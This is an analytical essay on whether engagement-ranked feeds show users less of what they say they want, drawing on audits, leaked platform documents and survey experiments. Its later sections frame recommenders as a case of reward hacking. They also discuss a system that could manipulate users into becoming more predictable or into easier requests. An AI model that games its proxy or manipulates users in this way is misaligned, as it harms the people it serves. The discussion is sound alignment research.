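Facebook's unranked feed was also worse than the newest-first feed in the Twitter audit. It contained twice the usual number of posts from public pages that people did not follow, often shown because a friend had commented on them. Facebook normally demotes such posts heavily because people complain about them. Its usual ranking included these quality judgments as well as engagement predictions, so the experiment supports the whole ranking and not engagement prediction alone.

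The leaked accounts are also hard to reconcile on time spent. Big Technology, Kantrowitz's newsletter, reports that people scrolled for longer but opened Facebook less and less often as the test went on. A 2024 review cites a leaked document about a partly chronological feed in 2018, in which time spent had fallen 3 percent after ten days and was still falling. If this was the same test, people may have visited less often but spent longer in the feed each time.

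Facebook employees saw the results of tests that removed feed ranking as evidence in ranking's favour. A 2014 internal report was titled "Feed ranking is good", according to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which summarises *Washington Post* reporting. In that report's test, people without ranking spent less time in the feed, posted less and logged in less often. This proves they were worse off only if engagement measures what people want.

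In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe an internal presentation from May 2018 in which an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" but still had doubts. The employee argued that ranking lets users add friends they hardly care about with almost no downside, because those friends' posts seldom appear. Other employees disagreed. If the argument is right, ranking had helped to fill people's friend lists with near-strangers, and switching it off suddenly exposed users to all of them. People who had always had an unranked feed might have chosen fewer friends and been happier with the feed.

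### Posts that are "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people, according to leaked documents reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). A Facebook team trained a model to predict these answers and used it to demote posts that users would probably call bad.

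The first version made objectionable posts less visible but also reduced how often people opened Facebook. The team wrote that the results were good except for this decrease, which led them to try a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable content in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

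This is the clearest known case of a survey signal conflicting with engagement. But people can answer the question, like the survey on what should go viral, with opinions about what others should see, so the case does not show that people were getting posts they did not want.

The choice of question may not have been neutral either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports a claim by former employees that Facebook chose the question's wording because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The paper warns that a company can test questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change.

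### Short-term losses and long-term gains

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms, supplemented by published research and leaked documents. Several authors work for platforms, and some of the review's claims are based on what participants reported in private.

"What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking" (2024) reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people coming back than a chronological feed does, with effects lasting for months or years, and that other signals can improve on it. Participants in the workshop behind the paper often found that content with higher predicted engagement scored lower on measures of quality, especially political and health content. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with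 posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

How a better ranking affects engagement depends partly on how long the company waits. Experiments that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks. The review describes two tests in which the result later reversed:

- YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or sensational. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.
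- Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

A company that relied on the early results would have rejected YouTube's change and might have dropped Facebook's quality measures. Both tests used each platform's judgments of quality rather than viewers' answers, so they show only that short-term and long-term engagement can conflict.

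The evidence on surveys was more limited in 2024. Five of the seven platforms said they used surveys about individual posts or videos in some way, and several said that predicted answers to at least one such survey correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this correlation. Meta's two accounts have since provided some, but one gives no retention figures and the other covers only 14 days.

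Predicted answers are also rough. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, and so explained about 4 percent of the variation. Wording affects the answers too. "Worth your time" is so easy a standard to meet that most people choose 4 or 5 out of 5, which may be why YouTube once offered the choices "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Changes to ranking seldom affect overall satisfaction with a platform. When Facebook began favouring interactions between friends in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5 percent.

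### Whether better survey answers cost engagement

One interpretation of these results is that engagement misses something people can report when asked. The clickbait survey, YouTube's ratings, the Reels model and the question about returning all support this, although the question about returning may partly measure habit. Another interpretation is that engagement and stated preferences don't really conflict, because using survey answers in ranking can raise engagement. In the companies' figures, likes and visits rose or held steady when satisfaction rose.

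The two readings can both be true if a ranking misjudges individual videos in ways that also harm the platform. A viewer who clicks on ten misleading headlines may eventually stop clicking on anything. If the platform asks her about the headlines, it can correct its ranking before she loses interest, which benefits them both. In this case, the score for each item is a poor proxy for what she wants, even though her total engagement over a year might be a reasonably good one.

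But the published successes can't show that the two goals agree in general, because companies choose how much weight to give the survey answers. Here is an invented example:

| Weight on predicted survey answers | Videos rated highly | Sessions per 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 500 |
| Low | 42% | 503 |
| Medium | 45% | 500 |
| High | 48% | 480 |

A company that wants the most sessions would choose the low weight and could truthfully announce that satisfaction and engagement had both risen. Users would still get fewer of the videos they rate highly than they would under the high weight. Facebook followed this pattern in the 2020 experiment when it tried a strong version, lost sessions and settled for a weaker one. That result became public only through a leak. To find out how far survey answers and engagement conflict, outsiders would need the results for every weight a company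 tried, including those it rejected.

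## Whether the evidence establishes proxy divergence

The audits, experiments and surveys can support an argument with four premises:

1. Feeds rank posts to maximize engagement.
2. Engagement stands in for what users want.
3. What users say they want is a good measure of what they want.
4. When a feed ranks by engagement, users get less of what they say they want.

If all four premises are true, the proxy has diverged from its target. None of them is about polarization, so someone who thinks feeds have no effect on political attitudes could accept the whole argument.

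### How far feeds optimize engagement

Every large platform combines engagement with other factors in its ranking, such as survey answers or penalties for strangers' posts, so a defender of engagement could blame any bad result on those factors.

But most of the additions exist to correct errors caused by ranking on engagement. A feed without them would probably serve users worse, so an audit of a live feed is more likely to understate than to exaggerate how poorly engagement serves users. An addition that serves someone other than the user has the opposite effect. If Twitter did boost its owner's tweets, as Platformer alleged, the audit made engagement look worse than it is.

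Some systems optimize for more than immediate engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system for recommending Pins, the images and links that people save on Pinterest. Ideally, the system would choose Pins that lead the user to return and stay active within a set time after seeing them. It can't observe this outcome when it chooses a Pin, so it uses a prediction of what the user will do after opening the Pin as a proxy. A Pin that the user never opens gets no reward. The system therefore uses engagement as a proxy for retention, which may or may not reflect what the user wants.

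### Whose target engagement serves

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a platform whose only goal is to maximize total engagement, because engagement lets it sell advertising. The platform adds up the absolute value of every user's reaction to every item, so it would rather show a user a post she rates −4 than one she rates +3. If users coordinate their reactions to promote certain content instead of reacting truthfully, total engagement rises even though nobody's tastes have changed.

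If a platform's target is revenue, then high engagement is success, and unwanted posts are evidence of a conflict between the company and its users rather than of a faulty proxy. Similarly, a casino that measures success by hours spent at the tables hasn't picked a bad measure just because some gamblers regret their visit. The distinction matters because a company has its own reasons to fix a faulty measure, but may need pressure from competitors or regulators to address a conflict with its users.

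Platforms' public claims count against this reading. X says its ranking identifies content relevant to each person, Facebook has said that its ranking shows people what they want to see, and Meta named its survey model for Reels after users' "true interest". Users can fairly judge a feed by the standard its owner advertises. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that many papers on recommender systems also assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

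Companies' public claims may be marketing, so what they do after a survey finds a fault in their ranking is useful evidence. YouTube and Meta changed their rankings in response to surveys, but Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" to avoid losing visits. This suggests that platforms care about satisfying users, at least when they give up little by doing so. The four-premise argument can therefore show that engagement is a poor measure of what users want, but not that companies failed to get what they wanted.

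Short-term engagement can also be a poor proxy for the company's own goals, as Facebook's two-year test of removing quality measures showed.

### Flattering answers and loyal answers

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. A participant who enjoys angry tweets may say she doesn't want them. Comparing two feeds doesn't remove this bias, because the engagement feed contains more of the tweets people might be embarrassed to want.

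However, the bias would have to be large to explain the political result in the Twitter audit. On a scale from −1 to +1, political tweets in the engagement feed scored about 0.065 to 0.10 points lower than those in the newest-first feed, depending on how one averages the answers, and the share that were angry was 10 percentage points higher. If embarrassment were the whole explanation and affected all angry tweets equally, it would have to lower the rating of each by 0.65 to 1 point, and a full point is the difference between "yes" and "indifferent". Some participants may have lowered their ratings that much, but it is hard to believe that they did so on average, especially as they still accepted attacks on their opponents.

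People can also answer out of loyalty. A Democrat who says no to a Republican senator's tweet may be showing which side she is on, without considering whether she would find the tweet worth reading. Loyalty fits the audit better than embarrassment does, because participants tended to reject tweets from the other side and tweets attacking their own side.

Researchers could test for such answers by attaching a consequence to them. If participants knew that their real feeds would be based on their answers for the next month, those who said "no" only out of loyalty might lose posts they would have liked. None of the audits did this. Allcott and colleagues' participants accepted real limits on their phone use, but this doesn't show which posts they wanted.

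### Wants, choices and welfare

A more basic objection is that neither choices nor statements define what is good for a person. Behavioural welfare economics studies how to judge people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent. One proposal, by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when both are available. By this test, someone who clicks on a quarrel at midnight but turns it down in a survey at noon has no clear preference. The test can't determine which ranking serves her better without a reason to discard one of her choices, such as evidence that she misunderstood the options.

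Writing about AI systems in general, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or an overall judgment in its favour. These can differ, as in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, where people enjoyed one kind of article more but felt better off after reading another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences adapt to what is available. A user whose feed has been full of quarrels for years might therefore sincerely ask for more of them.

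Their paper also gives a reason to ask people what they want. It cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues what she wants from one who systematically does the opposite. The second kind of person is absurd, but clicks alone can't rule her out, so anyone who infers preferences from clicks needs an assumption that comes from somewhere else. Survey answers can help to supply it, although interpreting them also requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say.

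Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. This favours a considered survey answer over a quick tap. The suggestion is less helpful for comparing one behaviour with another, as the example of replies on X showed.

The objection also has less force when the question is narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually weigh their values against each other in a limited setting, such as buying groceries, and that a single score can then represent their preferences reasonably well. Whether someone wants tweets like this one when she uses Twitter is a similarly narrow question. But her preferences may have changed over ten years on Twitter, so whether those years have been good for her is a broader question.

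For broader questions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI system by standards that suit its social role rather than by its user's preferences. For a feed, these might include accuracy or fairness to the people posts are about, which a user's own ratings could fail to reflect. But the argument about engagement requires only that survey answers contain information about what people want that engagement lacks, not that they define welfare.

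### The MovieLens test of people's guesses

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence on how well people can predict their own reactions to films. It uses data from MovieLens, a non-commercial site where members rate films and get recommendations. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. For 551 of these guesses, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months.

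Chen and colleagues compared the guesses with predictions by the site's recommender and by three models they trained. The matrix factorization model infers hidden dimensions of taste from millions of ratings. The item neighborhood model uses the member's ratings of similar films. The third model combines all the machine predictions with other information about the film and the member.

| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
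|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighborhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members' guesses also contained information that the machine predictions lacked. Adding the guesses to the combined model raised the explained variation in later ratings from 34 percent to 51 percent.

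Chen and colleagues checked whether members had simply remembered their guesses and given matching ratings. They used 238 films that members said they had not seen but had rated at least 30 days earlier. The guesses could not have influenced these old ratings, yet the two correlated at 0.67. The models did slightly better on these films, at 0.69 to 0.73, probably because they had a lot of data on both the films and the members.

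These results count against the view that people are poor at predicting what they will like, although psychologists have found support for it in other settings. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event.

However, films differ from feeds in ways that limit the comparison. People know a good deal about a film before they watch it, from the trailer, the cast or a friend, but they usually learn what a post contains only by reading it. Choosing a film for the evening also leaves less room for impulse than scrolling does.

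The recommenders in the study learned mainly from ratings, not from clicks or viewing time. The study therefore compares people's guesses with predictions based mainly on other statements, so it can't show that asking people works better than tracking their engagement. The outcome was also a rating, which can differ from how much someone enjoyed the film. For example, a member may correctly predict that she will give a famous classic five stars, even if she doesn't enjoy watching it.

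The most relevant comparison for a feed is how well each method orders items for one person. Members' guesses were clearly better at this than MovieLens's own recommender, but their lead over the three trained models was small enough to be due to chance. The sample was also unusual, because MovieLens members are film enthusiasts, they ignored 98.8 percent of the prompts, and only about 2 percent of their guesses had a usable later rating. They rated 10.2 percent of the films they expected to give five stars, compared with 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one.

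### Users who react to steer their feeds

People sometimes click "like" to tell an algorithm something, so the distinction drawn so far between statements and behaviour is not always clear. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether listeners do this, using a music player they built. They analysed data from 657 people who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, some participants were told that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, others were told that it would pay more attention to listening time, and the rest got no information about it. The player actually chose every song at random.

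Participants who heard about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. The two groups had the same selection of songs and presumably similar tastes, so the difference came from what they believed about the algorithm.

Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They were apparently giving up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm their tastes. Cen and colleagues doubt that participants were just trying to please them, because the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls not mentioned in the instructions.

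In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent said they steer algorithms in ordinary life. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied widely between runs. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others said they avoid liking songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar ones.

A rise in engagement can therefore mean that recommendations have got worse. If a new algorithm suggests poor songs, users may press "like" more often to try to correct it, and the company may read the increase as approval. But steering can also make engagement a better proxy. The Blink-182 listener's thumbs-up was an accurate sign of what she wanted to hear next, even though it didn't reflect her opinion of the song. The experiment covered only music in an artificial setting, and it didn't test whether steering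 gets people better recommendations.

Survey answers can have the same problem once they affect the feed. Participants in the Twitter audit had no reason to answer strategically, because their answers changed nothing on Twitter. If a platform ranked by survey answers, users who understood the system might exaggerate to get more of a favourite topic. Answers given in an audit may therefore be more candid than answers given to a platform that has announced it ranks by them.

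### Random and systematic error

Any measure of what people want contains some error. Whether the error can make a feed worse than no ranking depends partly on whether it is random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common model of imperfect choice, known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, U(c) is the value she expects from it, and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. If β is 1 and she chooses between a post worth 2 to her and a post worth 1, she picks the better post 73 percent of the time. Her mistakes are random, so a platform that observes enough choices will still rank the two posts correctly.

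Now suppose the worse post is also provocative, and that this affects her choice as much as 1.5 extra units of value would. She picks it 62 percent of the time, although it is still worth only 1 to her. More data will make the platform more confident in the wrong order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's mistakes are often systematic in this way, and they criticize models that treat them as noise.

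Random error makes a ranking less useful but shouldn't normally make it harmful. If predicted engagement and stated value are linearly related with correlation r, posts z standard deviations (SD) above average on predicted engagement will be about r × z SD above average on stated value. With a correlation of 0.2, posts 1.5 SD above average on predicted engagement would be 0.3 SD above average on stated value. A perfect predictor would do five times as well, but users still gain from the ranking.

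Random error in Twitter's predictions therefore can't easily explain the 0.18 SD fall for political tweets. Either the error was systematic or the engagement feed drew on a worse supply of political tweets, and the audit can't fully separate these explanations.

Agan and colleagues' first film experiment provides clearer evidence of systematic error. They attached names to films at random, so the bias that the algorithm learned from rushed choices could not have arisen because a participant's own group recommended better films. But this evidence concerns race and gender in a list of films, not political anger.

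### Reward hacking relative to a reference feed

Researchers in AI use the term "reward hacking" for cases in which a system does well on its proxy but badly on the true objective. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it relative to a reference policy, meaning some ordinary way of acting that the designers could have kept. Their definition has two conditions:

- Under the reference policy, the proxy and the true objective have a positive correlation.
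- A policy optimized for the proxy achieves less of the true objective than the reference policy does.

In symbols, the second condition is

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true objective, π is the optimized policy, π_base is the reference policy, and J is the average amount of R that a policy earns over time.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed is a sensible proxy. But the self-driving cars that maximize average speed do so by blocking the highway entrances. Traffic already on the highway moves freely while everyone else waits indefinitely, and journeys become far longer than with ordinary drivers.

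The six posts in the opening section show the same thing. The posts in the newest-first feed had predicted engagement of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user rated them +1, 0 and −1, so engagement orders them exactly as her ratings do. In the version where she dislikes the concert clip, her ratings average −0.33 for the engagement feed and 0 for the newest-first feed. This meets both conditions for reward hacking, but checking the proxy only on the newest-first feed would not have revealed the problem.

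The first condition excludes measures that were poor from the start. Under the second, a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it still beats the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than an earlier one by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is safe from hacking only if it is equivalent to the true objective apart from its scale. Almost any engagement score would fail that test, so we learn little about feeds when one does.

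The next table applies the second condition to the main findings.

| Finding | True objective | Reference | Did the ranking do worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit, all tweets | Tweets users want | Newest-first feed | No |
| Twitter audit, political tweets | Tweets users want | Newest-first feed | Yes |
| Audit of values on X, Democrats | Fit with declared values | Posts from followed accounts | Probably |
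| Facebook's 2018 test | Fewer hidden posts | Mostly unranked feed | No |
| Khambatta and colleagues' "actual" recommendations | Feeling better off | Random article | No |
| Bluesky experiment | Enjoyment | Newest-first feed | No such result reported |

No finding about a whole feed clearly meets the condition. The audit of values on X comes closest, but it left out posts from strangers. Mozilla's figures on regret don't qualify, because search isn't another way to rank a feed. Meta's survey-model results show that its earlier ranking could be improved, but not that it was worse than a simple baseline.

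The political tweets in the Twitter audit meet the second condition if we treat them as a feed of their own. We don't know whether they meet the first, because Milli and colleagues did not have Twitter's engagement predictions for the tweets in the newest-first feed. Predicted engagement may have tracked what people wanted among ordinary political tweets and stopped doing so among the extreme ones that Twitter selected, which would be reward hacking. Or people may have always engaged most with the political tweets they least wanted, in which case engagement was a bad proxy for this kind of content from the start. To find out, researchers would need engagement predictions and ratings for tweets from a newest-first feed.

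Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee about when optimizing a proxy is safe:

Gain in objective ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Gains in the proxy and the objective are both measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The correlation between the proxy and the objective is r, and χ² measures how far the optimized policy's choices differ from the reference policy's. With r at 0.5 and χ² at 1, a gain of 1 SD in the proxy guarantees a gain of at least 0.27 SD in the objective, but a gain of 0.8 SD in the proxy does not guarantee any gain in the objective.

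The guarantee doesn't apply if the optimized policy picks things the reference policy never would. Twitter's engagement feed did this whenever it showed a tweet from an account the user didn't follow, so even a strong correlation among posts from followed accounts would guarantee nothing about posts from other accounts. X's penalty for such posts is a crude way to keep the feed closer to the one users chose.

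### Recommenders as an example in AI alignment

Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often use recommenders as a real case of a machine pursuing the wrong objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a well-known version in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can succeed by changing its users as well as by catering to their tastes. He suggests that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to push users toward such views.

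Russell's version of the example depends on the disputed claim that feeds change people's politics. A version based on user value needs only the claim that a feed ranked by engagement shows people some posts they would rather not see. Laidlaw and colleagues already use the example in roughly this way, citing recommenders as a case in which carefully designed reward functions led to bad experiences for users.

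This narrower version keeps much of the example's usefulness. Engineers could not measure what they wanted, so they chose a measurable substitute, and the system favored whatever scored well on it. The substitute worked passably on average but failed for one kind of content. Engineers could not have seen this failure from the engagement figures alone, because people really did react to the posts. The example also comes from a widely used product, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues ran their own tests in simulations and a laboratory version of language-model training.

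But the user-value version can't show that a system plans. X's formula scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get from the viewer. It doesn't reward a post for making her easier to provoke next month, so the feed could keep showing her unwanted posts indefinitely without tending to change her.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain why results from such one-step decisions may not carry over to longer tasks. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, because the proxy rewarded saving money. Each decision looked almost normal, but over time the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A survey about single posts could miss a similar cumulative effect on users.

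Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish bounded tools from systems that pursue reward across many situations. An assistant of the second kind could have a reason to manipulate its user into making requests that are easier to satisfy. Russell's click-maximizer resembles that assistant, while a formula that scores posts one at a time is closer to a bounded tool.

The Pinterest system falls somewhere between them. Its ideal objective counts the user's future behaviour and allows for changes in the user over time, so a system that fully optimized it could benefit from changing the user. This shows only a possible incentive, and whether the system actually changes users would need to be tested. Researchers could train one recommender on immediate reactions and another on long-term returns, then check whether the second made its users more predictable. They could not rely on asking users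 whether they wanted the posts, because users might say yes even if the recommender had changed what they want.
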